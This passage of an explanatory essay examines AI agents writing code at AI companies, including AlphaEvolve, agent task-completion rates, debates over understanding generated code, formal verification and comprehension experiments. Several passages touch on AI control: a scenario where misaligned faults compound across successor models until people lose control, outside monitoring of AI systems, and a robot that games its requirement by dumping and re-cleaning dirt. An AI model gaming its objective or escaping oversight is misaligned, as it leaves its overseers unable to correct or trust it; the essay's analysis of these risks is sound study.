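2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt and asks a language model, in 2025 a version of Gemini, for specific replacements.
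3. Ordinary code makes the replacements, and the evaluation function scores the new program.
4. The new program goes into the database with its score. The database favors the best programs but keeps some variety, so that the search does not spend all its time refining one idea.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with a program that trains an image classifier. In the example, the current version has three blocks of layers and labels 86.2% of the images correctly. The language model proposes six blocks and a change to the optimizer, the rule that decides how far to move each weight at each step:

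```
before:  optax.adam(learning_rate)
after:   optax.adamw(learning_rate, weight_decay=1e-4)
```

The new rule also shrinks the weights a little at every step, which makes the network less likely to memorize its training images. Unlike the random mutations of the 2015 search, the proposal comes with a short paragraph in which the language model explains that a bigger network can learn more complex features and that the new optimizer should help it with unseen images. This explanation may not be the true reason for any improvement, because AlphaEvolve keeps a program for its score and not for the explanation. To find out, a developer would have to undo each change separately and train again, as Jozefowicz and colleagues did when they removed parts of the LSTM.

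In one project, AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that uses neural-network training methods to look for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Over 15 rounds, it changed the optimizer, the starting values, the loss and the hyperparameter ranges. It also added several kinds of random noise, with comments explaining that the noise encourages exploration. The resulting program found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method until then, which dated from 1969. Mathematicians can check the new method without understanding the code that found it.

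AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of the Gemini models it runs on. Training Gemini involves multiplying very large matrices. A kernel, a small program written for a particular chip, does this by cutting each matrix into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on many details of the chip. Engineers had written a rule for choosing the size, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better one, scoring each candidate by the kernel's running time on real chips. Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from actual use, gave AlphaEvolve half of them, and kept the other half to test whether the new rule worked on other shapes.

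The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The total saving is much smaller because the kernel does only part of the work. If the kernel became 1.23 times as fast and this saved 1% of the total, it had been taking up about a twentieth of the training time. A gain of 1% is still valuable because training is so expensive. The search also saved engineering time, although Google's accounts differ on how much. Novikov and colleagues say it replaced several months of work with days, while Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says it replaced weeks of work.

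**Readable code.** Google's reasons for wanting readable code come from another project, a rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centers. A machine that has run out of memory cannot take more jobs even if its processor is half idle, so a good rule avoids using up one resource before the other. AlphaEvolve found this one, which gives each available machine a score and sends the job to the highest:

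```
score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)
```

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c and m are equal. A machine on which the job would take half of each scores −3, while one on which it would take 80% of the free processor capacity and 20% of the free memory scores −5.25. The rule therefore gives higher scores to machines with plenty of room on which the job would use both resources evenly. A reader can work this out with a little algebra. It is less obvious why the four terms should count equally, but the rule did well in simulations and then in use, where it recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

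Google could instead have trained a neural network by reinforcement learning to choose the machines. Novikov and colleagues preferred AlphaEvolve because its code performed better and because engineers can interpret, debug, predict and easily deploy it. A neural network's rule for choosing machines would have been hard to read from its weights, so generated code can make a system less opaque in this respect.

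Google also limited the damage that a bad rule could do. The scheduling rule only ranks machines that other software has already found suitable for the job, and the tiling rule only changes how the kernel divides a multiplication. Even if engineers never read either rule, a flaw in one could slow the system but would not make its results wrong.

Other uses of AlphaEvolve come closer to unreadable code. In one, it edited the intermediate code that a compiler had produced for the attention mechanism of a Gemini-like network, which lets the model relate each word to the others. The compiler's makers had meant this code only for debugging. AlphaEvolve made the main kernel 32% faster, and human experts then had to confirm that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve in its work on new AI chips. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve*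 (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, says that it proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the next generation of chips. An engineer can read a circuit like that without knowing why anyone would design it that way, which was also the difficulty with MUT1.

These are Google's own accounts of its successes, and they leave out most of the failed attempts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) shows more of the work involved. Its researchers used AlphaEvolve to search for better probes, which are small networks that detect something specific from a larger model's internal activity. They first had to design the environment for the search. After a small run, they checked the results against measurements the search had not used, and had to work out why the programs did worse on these than on the scores AlphaEvolve was optimizing.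 Then they ran a larger search and dealt with parts of the system that had become too slow. Researchers who work this way learn a good deal about the problem, even if they write little of the final code.

### How often agents finish the job

AlphaEvolve needs a task that a program can score. Much of the work at an AI company is harder to score, and OpenAI has measured how often its agents complete such work without help. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on November 18, 2026, agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

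The rates vary widely by task. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
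| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

The agents do best at monitoring and answering questions, and worst at building software. This is compatible with Anthropic's 80%, even if the two companies' agents are equally good, because the companies measure different things. If an agent writes 500 lines and a person has to correct ten of them, OpenAI would not count the task as completed unaided, but Anthropic would still attribute nearly all of the lines to Claude. To correct them, the person also has to understand at least part of the code. A low completion rate therefore means that people are still learning about the system as they repair it, and they will learn less this way as the agents improve.

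Part of the improvement since March may come from the choice of tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegate. They could have learned to give the agents more suitable work, which would raise the completion rate, or begun to trust the agents with harder work, which would lower it.

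The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a more skeptical conclusion from the same kind of data. He estimates that agents can succeed 80% of the time on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. His figure for OpenAI is more generous than the company's own because he allows for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Forecasts based on standard tests had suggested many hours. Naam is mainly arguing about how fast AI will progress, but an 80% standard is also sensible for deciding whether to check an agent's work. At a 46% success rate, a researcher who accepted the work on every two-to-four-hour task without reading it would accept more failures than successes.

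Researchers nevertheless give agents more work than anyone can follow as it happens. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. According to Infobae, agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. About two thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once at their busiest. Some of the agents' time is spent waiting and watching, which produces little code to read, but a researcher with four agents writing software has to choose which parts to look at.

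### What people still do

People still choose most of the goals. Anthropic says its engineers can give Claude a vaguely described problem and let it choose the method, but that Claude remains much weaker at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people at OpenAI set priorities, assess results and decide whether to develop or deploy a system. Agents there rarely do high-level planning. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

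Anthropic tried to measure the gap in judgment between models and researchers. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. The models are improving at this task, but the test does not show that they choose better than researchers in general.

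In an Anthropic study of AI supervision, people chose the problem and the scoring, and Claude agents designed every experiment themselves. The goal was to use a weak model to train a stronger one nearly as well as correct answers could. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, but the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

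METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research. It found that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI, which mainly assisted researchers who remained in control. It also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at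 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Most of the ideas behind new models also still come from people, though this is less clear than before. OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas for two recent models came from. Infobae reports that for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the researchers responsible for pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) credited people with every idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change.

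## Three views on whether people need to understand generated code

Agents now write much of the code at AI companies, and computer scientists disagree about whether anyone has to understand it. Some believe that people must understand whatever they deploy. Others think developers can treat generated code much like the compilers and libraries they have never read. Advocates of formal verification mainly want proof that the code does what it should.

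Each view concerns a different sense of "opaque". Those who want people to understand the code worry that nobody has read it or knows the reasons for it. Those who consider generated code ordinary point out that people can at least read it, unlike a neural network's weights. Those who rely on proof would accept code that is opaque in all three senses, as long as a computer has checked the proof.

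### People must understand what they deploy

In 2015, AI systems could not yet write much useful code, and researchers who wrote about understanding it were considering future systems. Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion—And How to Prevent One*, asked what it would take for AI systems to build ever better AI systems without people. He named four steps: a system would have to run experiments on the world, use the results to discover structures that make otherwise intractable problems solvable, design algorithms and devices that exploit those structures, and give its creations the autonomy and resources to repeat the cycle.

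Dietterich thought that only the last step, in which a system grants autonomy and resources to the systems it creates, was dangerous. Researchers had already demonstrated automated algorithm design several times, but he knew of no system that had taken this last step. Almost no AI system of the time designed algorithms automatically. He considered regulating the practice but expected such rules to be hard to enforce. He preferred to limit the resources that a new system gets, as engineers do whenever they test a device. He argued that people should understand the new knowledge and capabilities before devoting large resources to them.

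Automated design is now routine at AI companies, so regulators could no longer treat it as rare. Dietterich's other safeguard is still available because people decide which systems get large amounts of computing power. But according to Anthropic, agents already hand hours of work to other agents, which is a small version of his fourth step. His rule also leaves open how much someone has to understand. A person could know what a new system can and cannot do without having read its code.

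In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) asked for a stricter kind of assurance, with proofs that a system has certain exactly stated properties. They called this verification and summed it up as "Did I build the system right?" They thought it would be especially difficult for systems that improve themselves. Verification was one of several priorities in the article, which was the basis for an open letter that nearly 7,000 people signed.

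The difficulty comes from a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove that it is free of contradictions, unless it contains one. Suppose an AI system replaces itself with a new version only after proving that everything the new version proves will be true. If both versions reason within the same formal system, that proof would also show that the formal system is free of contradictions. The AI system could therefore approve only successors that reason in a weaker formal system than its own, and the formal system would get weaker with each generation. Russell and colleagues did not know whether anyone could get around this.

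The obstacle arises when one system has to trust another's reasoning in general, without knowing what that reasoning will be about. People can still prove that a particular program sorts lists, or that a piece of training code computes the right loss. The obstacle is a reason to be careful with machines that approve their own successors, but it has little bearing on an engineer who merges an agent's code today.

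#### Storey's argument

Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, argues that people need to understand everyday generated code. In her view, a team that runs a system will have to change it, and to do that safely, people on the team have to know why its parts are the way they are. Until now, people have picked up much of that knowledge by writing the code, since even someone writing messy code has to work out what it should do. When an agent writes the code, they don't have to work this out. A team that uses agents will therefore lose the ability to change its system safely, unless it gains the understanding in some other way.

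Storey saw this happen in an entrepreneurship course she taught. By week eight, one team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something unexpected. They blamed messy code, but when she questioned them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. The story illustrates her argument but is weak evidence for it, because hurried students got into this state long before they had AI, and there was no comparable team working without it.

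The students had not written down their reasons either. Storey calls this intent debt, a lack of records of the goals, constraints and reasons behind a system. She thinks teams should record their intent when they make a decision, because it can be impossible to recover later. Agents need these records too, because without them an agent might "correct" Excel's deliberate treatment of 1900 as a leap year.

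Storey's premise about learning through writing is the easiest to question. People also learn about code by reviewing it, and she recommends walkthroughs in which developers explain code they did not write. She also suggests asking an agent to build a feature again with a different design or different tests, since this now takes little effort and may help people rebuild their understanding. But she warns teams against letting AI write all the explanations, because a team could end up with good documents about a system that none of its members has thought through.

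Some readers of Storey's first post on cognitive debt, including Michael Würsch, objected that such debt is just poor engineering, which clear specifications and rigorous reviews would prevent. In *cognitive debt revisited*, Storey (2026) agrees in principle but argues that the incentives have changed. When code took a long time to write, a team's understanding had time to keep up. Now even a disciplined team has to slow itself down on purpose, and the people under most pressure to move quickly are the least likely to do so.

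People may not notice that they need to understand generated code. Storey cites research by Shaw and Nave on "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI system's output with very little scrutiny. This made people more confident even when the AI was wrong. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes an employee who describes noticing the problem late, on days when everything breaks: "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

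#### When models build their successors

Anthropic applies the same worry to AI development as a whole. In one of its three scenarios for the future, AI systems design and build their own successors. Today's models are occasionally misaligned (they act against their developers' intentions). In this scenario, such faults might compound from one model to the next, "growing more frequent but less understood", until people lose control. Anthropic also describes a good outcome, in which the models solve the problem themselves or stop when they should. It says it is least certain about this part of the scenario.

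These faults would be in the models' behavior, and so in their unreadable weights. The training code still matters because it determines what a model learns from and which faults the developers measure. Someone who finds a strange behavior in a new model can look for the cause in that code, but this is much harder if nobody understands it.

### Generated code is ordinary code

In *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, Vivek Haldar, a software engineer and former engineering manager, gives the most direct reply to Storey's argument. He points out that people often take on debt deliberately. A mortgage lets a family move into a house decades before they could pay cash for it. A startup that is still looking for customers may be right to accept messy code, and perhaps code it does not understand, if it would otherwise run out of money before finding them. Haldar does not deny that debt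 can ruin the borrower, but he wants teams to weigh it like any other trade-off.

His deeper argument is about abstraction, which lets people use something without knowing what is underneath. Nobody writing an app in Python also thinks about the compiler, the processor and the physics of transistors. Naur wanted programmers to have a theory of their program, but they can hold such a theory in mind only because they can ignore the layers below. On this view, people need to understand whichever layer matters to the decision they are making, in enough detail to make that decision.

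Storey would accept most of that. She grants that no developer has ever understood all of a large system, and asks only that a team together understand enough to change it safely. She and Haldar disagree about whether generated code is a layer that developers can forget. To treat it that way, developers would need reason to think that they can read the code when they have to, or that they can control it without reading it.

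#### Source code and weights

Juliano (2019), in *Position Paper*, proposed overcoming the opacity of neural networks with a kind of machine learning that would search for a program instead of adjusting weights. The finished model would be source code that an ordinary engineer could read, check and change. Because the program would be both the model and its explanation, the explanation could not misdescribe the model, as researchers' explanations of neural networks can.

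He had no working system, and he expected the first results to be incomprehensible. His example of possible output includes a function called `_A141F416696C035A` that takes nine numbers with no meaningful names. He conceded that such source code "is just another type of opaque model." He called this difficulty the labeling problem. A learner would have to choose names, comments and familiar programming patterns that make sense to people, and he suspected that a full solution would require general AI. Restricting a learner to readable programs might also make it miss better ones. He therefore suggested generating a readable program first and then a faster one, with a proof that the two are equivalent.

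Language models have since made good progress on the labeling problem by choosing sensible names and writing comments, as AlphaEvolve did when it added noise to a search program. But Juliano wanted the AI model itself to be readable. Most of the generated code at AI companies trains a neural network or supports that work, and the result is another set of weights. The advantage of source code over weights therefore applies where generated code replaces a network, as Google's rule for assigning jobs to machines did.

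#### Anthropic's claim of parity

Generated training code may be as readable as the code it replaces. Anthropic defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. Many of its staff believe that, by the second standard, Claude's code was still worse than human-written code at the company in late 2025 and roughly as good by June 2026. Anthropic expected it to be better within the year.

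The evidence for this is staff opinion, and Anthropic acknowledges that its staff do not fully agree. A highlighted sentence in the same article leaves out the disagreement and states parity as a fact. The company reports no test of how well its engineers understand Claude's code. Its engineers have good reason to care about the answer because they have to maintain the code, but they also work for the company that makes Claude.

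Even if the claim is right, developers may still not understand the code. Storey had already made this point in her first post, quoted by Willison (2026), where she wrote that even when agents produce code that could be easy to understand, the people involved "may have simply lost the plot". A developer who opens a colleague's clear but unfamiliar file can ask the colleague about it. Another Anthropic employee recalls that small requests for help used to create "a little mutual awareness" between people, and that asking Claude does not.

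#### Control without reading

Developers might also control generated code without looking inside it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected companies to automate AI research one task at a time, with many separate tools, and argued against the common picture of a single agent that keeps rewriting itself. In his phrase, "stable systems build stable systems". A translation program, for example, would not contain the tools for developing translation programs or change while in use, so its makers could test it thoroughly before releasing it.

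Drexler accepted that some parts would remain opaque, but he thought people could still know what information a part receives, what its makers trained it to do and how much computing power it has. Even an opaque part cannot pass on information it never had. People could also monitor which services a system calls on. If a system that organizes food production requests help with cooking, nobody needs to worry, but a request for help with synthesizing neurotoxins should raise an alarm.

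Drexler also distinguished three ways for people to be involved: taking part in the research, guiding it by setting goals and judging results, and monitoring it so that they can intervene. Only taking part slows the research down. He concluded that basic AI research could run very fast without people taking part, because its products are algorithms and tools that need not affect the outside world directly. Applications would need much closer human guidance, which their developers would want anyway to build something useful.

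AI development in 2026 partly matches this picture. Claude edits code that will train a later model, rather than rewriting its own weights as it works, and people can test the later model before they release it. But Drexler expected specialized tools, and the companies use general ones. The same Claude models that customers use also work on Anthropic's training systems, and a general model's abilities are much harder to list than a translation program's. Drexler's outside controls are also software. If agents write the code that limits and monitors other agents, someone has to understand at least that code, or check it in some other way.

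### The limits of the compiler analogy

The most common argument for leaving generated code unread is an analogy with compilers. A programmer writes Python or C, other software turns it into machine instructions, and almost nobody reads those instructions. By the same reasoning, a programmer could write a request in English and leave the generated Python unread.

Critics usually reply that a compiler is predictable and a language model is not. The security company Trail of Bits makes this point in *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), which describes compilers as faithful translators. A programmer who gives a language model the same prompt twice will probably get two different programs. The programmer can turn off most of the randomness, but an update to the model will still change the results. In *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, Haldar thinks this objection misses the point of the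 analogy, which is that programmers can now express themselves at a higher level. He adds that engineers have always built things out of unreliable parts.

A more serious difference, according to Keles, is that code has an exact meaning, while many different programs can satisfy a request in English. For example, the right program for "write a function that tells me whether a year is a leap year" depends on whether it is for payroll, historical dates or exchanging dates with Excel. The request doesn't specify the use, so the model has to pick a program. A compiler doesn't have to make this choice, because `y % 4 == 0` always means the same thing.

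Keles's point holds even if the model's output isn't random. A model that always returned the same program for the leap-year request would still be returning one of several that fit it, and the person who asked might not know which. Randomness does little harm when the specification is exact. Hüffner used a solver to find the constants for his leap-year check, and if it had returned different ones, he could have tested them on every year in the same way. So the lack of a specification weakens the analogy more than the lack of repeatable output does.

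Programmers can discard a compiler's output because they can produce it again from the source code at any time, but they mostly have to keep the code an agent generates. Haldar accepts that, except for some kinds of apps, a team cannot yet discard generated code, keep the specification and confidently generate the code again. The generated code is then the only complete record of what the system does, and anyone who wants to change the system has to work from it.

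Libraries are a closer comparison than compilers, since they are ordinary code that most of their users have never read. But a popular library has documentation, maintainers who know it, and thousands of other users who run into its bugs. Code that an agent has just written for one company has only that company as a user, and there may be nobody who knows why it was written that way.

Haldar thinks the present stage is awkward for a reason Lisanne Bainbridge gave in a 1983 paper about factories and other industrial plants. Automation took over the easy, regular work and left people to watch the machines and step in when something went wrong, so they had to handle the rarest and hardest cases with less practice than before. Coding agents put programmers in the same position, because they work well enough that people stop writing code but not well enough to go unchecked. Haldar's account of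 the present is close to Storey's, but he expects better agents to solve the problem.

### Checked behavior is what counts

If the main problem is the lack of an exact specification, one remedy is to write one. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI system prove that its code is correct than have a person review it, and given such a proof, he would prefer generated code to handwritten code. De Moura (2026) makes a similar case at greater length in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* He has a stake in the answer because he created Lean, a programming language and proof checker that many AI companies use.

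They argue that people read code to make sure it does the right thing, but that reading is not very good at this. De Moura cites Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that exposed the private communications of millions of people and went unnoticed through two years of code review. A proof covers every possible input. Until recently, proofs took too much work for most software, and the seL4 operating-system kernel needed about 23 lines of proof for every line of code. But language models are learning to write proofs, and Kleppmann points out that their mistakes do little harm because the proof checker rejects a bad proof and the model has to try again. Once proofs take little work, he expects programmers to ignore generated code just as they ignore a compiler's output.

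This addresses the weakest point of the compiler analogy. The programmer again supplies an exact statement of what the program must do, and it no longer matters that the model might write a different program tomorrow. People have to trust the checker rather than the model, and de Moura puts the checker's core at a few thousand lines, short enough for a person to read in full. He wants independent programmers to reimplement the checker in other languages as a cross-check, and he thinks no company should supply both the AI that writes the code and the system that verifies it.

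De Moura shares Storey's worry that engineers stop understanding their systems. He argues that writing code by hand forced people to design carefully, and that AI removes this useful friction along with the useless kind. He would have people write specifications instead, which forces them to decide what a system must do and what could go wrong. A simple, slow program can serve as the specification for a fast one. For the leap-year function, the specification would be the readable line with the century rule. A proof would show that Hüffner's three-instruction version gives the same answers for the years it covers, so a person who understood the readable line would not need to decode the faster version.

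On this view, people still have to understand the specification, but not the code. How much easier that is depends on the program. De Moura thinks that writing a specification is easier than writing a fast program that meets it. Russell and colleagues reported the common observation that a correct specification can be harder to write than correct code. Both can be right, because De Moura's examples include compression, encryption and databases, where experts can say fairly exactly what they want, while Russell and colleagues were writing about machines that act in the world.

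They explained that a proof about such a machine establishes a statement of the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behavior satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is flawless, the machine can do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ is not what people wanted. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that is required to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, the best way to meet the requirement is to repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. No proof would reveal this error, because nobody has a formal definition of "what people wanted" to compare ψ with.

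The same thing can happen with conventional software. One property that de Moura presents for a compression program is that decompressing compressed data always returns the original. Users want this, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. He also describes an encryption library that passes all its tests but takes slightly longer with some secret keys than with others, which lets an attacker work out the key. A proof would catch this, as he says, if the specification required the same timing for every key. It would miss the flaw if the specification covered only inputs and outputs.

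Kleppmann acknowledges that the hard part will become knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people care about. He suggests that AI systems could translate between specifications and plain English, and thinks the risk of losing something in translation is manageable. De Moura also asks who decides what "correct" means, which cannot be settled by a checker. The specification of a voting system or of a program that monitors an AI contains value judgments. Making the specification formal and public lets people see and dispute those judgments, but does not settle them.

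Max Tegmark, who wrote the 2015 article with Russell and Dewey, has since argued for this approach in *Provably Safe AI*. In what he calls "vericoding", a person writes the specification and an AI system writes both the program and the proof. He also hopes for something close to Juliano's readable models. He conjectures that as AI systems become more intelligent, they will be able to turn more of what their networks have learned into ordinary code with proofs of safety. If he is right, this would address the weights as well as the training code.

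Storey's strongest objection is that a proof only shows that today's program meets today's specification. When a customer asks for something new, someone has to decide how to change the specification, and for that they need to know why it is the way it is. Kleppmann and de Moura could answer that the specification is much shorter than the code, so a team has less to remember, and that an AI system can write the new program and its proof. This answer works if the specification is short and people keep using it. Storey warns that specifications preserve a team's understanding only if the team actively works with them.

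### Four questions of fact

Much of this disagreement is about facts that researchers can investigate. Storey's argument depends on whether developers understand generated code less well than code they wrote themselves. Teams that leave generated code unread usually rely on tests in place of a compiler's guarantees, so their practice is safe only if passing the tests is good evidence that the code is correct. Drexler's case for fast, automated AI research assumes that people can judge its products from the outside, which would be a poor assumption if code that builds AI systems is especially hard to check. Kleppmann and de Moura would let people stop reading the code, which is right only if proofs, or perhaps AI reviewers, can find what a careful human reader would find.

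## Whether developers understand generated code less well than their own

If people learn a system by writing it, as Storey argues, developers who let a chatbot or an agent write it should know less about the result. Few researchers had tested this before 2025. Oertel and colleagues checked the 95 experiments on code comprehension in a 2023 survey and found none that tested participants on their own code. Researchers have since run at least six experiments comparing people who programmed with AI with people who wrote all or most of the code themselves. Programmers could read the code in all six, so these experiments concern the other two senses of "opaque". They mostly test whether developers have taken in the code they submit, and only occasionally whether they know the reasons for it.

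### Hunting for errors in three kinds of code

Oertel and colleagues published the most direct test in November 2026. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each participant received three small Java programming tasks: removing the last line break from a piece of text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating an invoice. They solved one task by hand and another with a chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task they assigned to each condition. They initially told participants that the study was about code quality and efficiency, so that nobody would study the code unusually hard. Every solution had to pass the researchers' tests.

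The researchers then planted errors in the code, four in each program a participant had produced and five in a ready-made program for the third task. Each error was a small change that still let the program compile, such as adding one to a number or reversing a condition. For example, changing `y % 100 != 0` to `y % 100 == 0` in the leap-year function would make it treat 2024 as an ordinary year. Participants had to find the errors by reading the code next to the task description, without other tools.

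| Code | Errors found | Estimated seconds per error found |
|---|---|---|
| Self-written | 88.5% | 32.5 |
| Generated with the chatbot | 80% | 41.6 |
| Unseen | 66.9% | 87.2 |

After adjustment for differences in task, order and experience, participants needed about 28% longer per error in generated code than in their own, and about 2.7 times as long in unseen code as in their own. (One sentence in the article reverses the second comparison.) The gap between generated and unseen code is well established. The gap between generated and self-written code is less certain, because the data are consistent with people taking anywhere from 1% to 38% less time in their own code.

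Programming took an average of 14.5 minutes with the chatbot and 24.7 without it. Searching for errors took only half a minute longer in generated code, so the chatbot saved about ten minutes overall. But participants missed one error in five in the generated code, compared with about one in nine in their own, and a missed error can later waste far more time than the chatbot saved.

Screen recordings show that participants did not use the time they saved to check the generated code. Of the 35 participants, 27 ran the test suite when they used the chatbot and 25 ran it when they did not. The number who ran the program itself was also about the same in both cases. Ten admitted in interviews that they had checked the generated code only superficially. One described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

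The error hunt partly measured memory. Participants said they had remembered the original line for 59% of the errors they found in their own code and 34% of those they found in generated code. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate remembering from understanding. The whole experiment took place in one session, and because memory fades, the advantage of having written the code might be smaller after a few months.

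The experiment was also far from how AI companies now work. It did not include agents, and each task required only a single method, which is one named block of code. The chatbot ran a compressed version of Qwen3-32B, a small open model, with its reasoning mode turned off. This model failed all ten attempts at the grading task when given only the task description, so participants often had to work out what was wrong. A stronger model would have left them less to repair, and they might have learned less, but its code might also have been closer to what they expected and therefore easier to follow.

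### Agents and complete programs

People do less of the work themselves with an agent than with a chatbot. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game like tic-tac-toe, but with a five-by-five board and two symbols per turn. Half the students had an agent that edited their files directly. The rest had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write the program themselves. Both tools used OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

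Each student then answered 12 questions about their own program. They could not open it, but some questions showed them a piece of it.

| Question | Agent | Limited chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

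Guessing would give 50% on the second question, so the agent's users barely recognised their own programs. But that question tests memory, and a developer who has forgotten which of two equivalent versions a file contains can open it. The third result is more worrying because the students who had used the agent were much worse at saying what the code was for, even with it in front of them. The groups did equally well on the fourth question. Balepur and colleagues think that question may have been too easy, or that the agent's users understood how the website behaved without understanding its code.

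The students then had 20 minutes to extend their programs with only the limited chatbot to help. They had to let a player win by taking all four corners, color the symbols, and add a reset button. Both groups did about equally well. According to the researchers' statistical model, the agent's users began with more complete programs but understood them less, and these two effects cancelled out. This is plausible, but students who answer questions well may also be better programmers, and the researchers could only partly correct for that with their short quiz on web programming. Either way, the agent's users were not measurably worse at the practical task, and understanding code matters mainly because it helps people do such tasks.

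*More Code, Less Understanding?*, by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, reports a larger experiment with 69 participants, of whom 14 were professional developers, 8 were researchers and the rest were students. Everyone did one task using any AI tools they liked and another without AI, and had up to 75 minutes for each. The professionals wrote a program for managing a gift list and added four features to the game Snake. OpenAI's o1 model then wrote technical questions about each person's code.

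The median participant correctly answered 87.5% of the questions about their code with AI and 100% without it. The median participant also completed more than twice as much of the task with AI. These scores could understate the difference in understanding, because at least half of the participants got every question right without AI, and an easy test hides differences among people who do well. They could also overstate it, because people who finish more of a program can face questions about more code.

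### Libraries and unfamiliar systems

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether developers learn a tool when AI helps them use it. The 52 participants had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which was able to write both full solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

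In Shen and Tamkin's study, the group with the AI assistant averaged 50% on a 27-point quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). Shen and Tamkin also call the difference 17%, although the 4.15 points they report come to about 15%. Participants with the assistant did not save a significant amount of time, partly because some spent many minutes writing questions to it. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors. The researchers attribute this to participants without AI running into more errors of their own, a median of three compared with one, and learning from fixing them.

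Most of these people were not beginners. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior engineers, but more than half reported at least seven years of coding. Unlike Oertel's and Balepur's participants, they knew that their understanding would be tested. The gap remained, though the researchers had also asked them to work as fast as they could. The quiz covered the library and not the programs they had just written, so the result is that participants who used AI learned less about the library, which is related to understanding one's own code but not the same.

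Two smaller experiments had people change a large system, and neither found a clear difference in how well they understood it. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added one feature to an unfamiliar sports application of 3,818 lines without AI, then another with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. They passed an average of 4.2 of the 13 tests without Copilot and 7.2 with it, but their scores on questions about the application were 52% without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

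Participants always used Copilot in the second task, when they already knew the application from the first. That familiarity should have raised their scores and may have hidden a drop caused by using Copilot, though tiredness could have lowered them. With 15 people, the experiment cannot show that Copilot made no difference.

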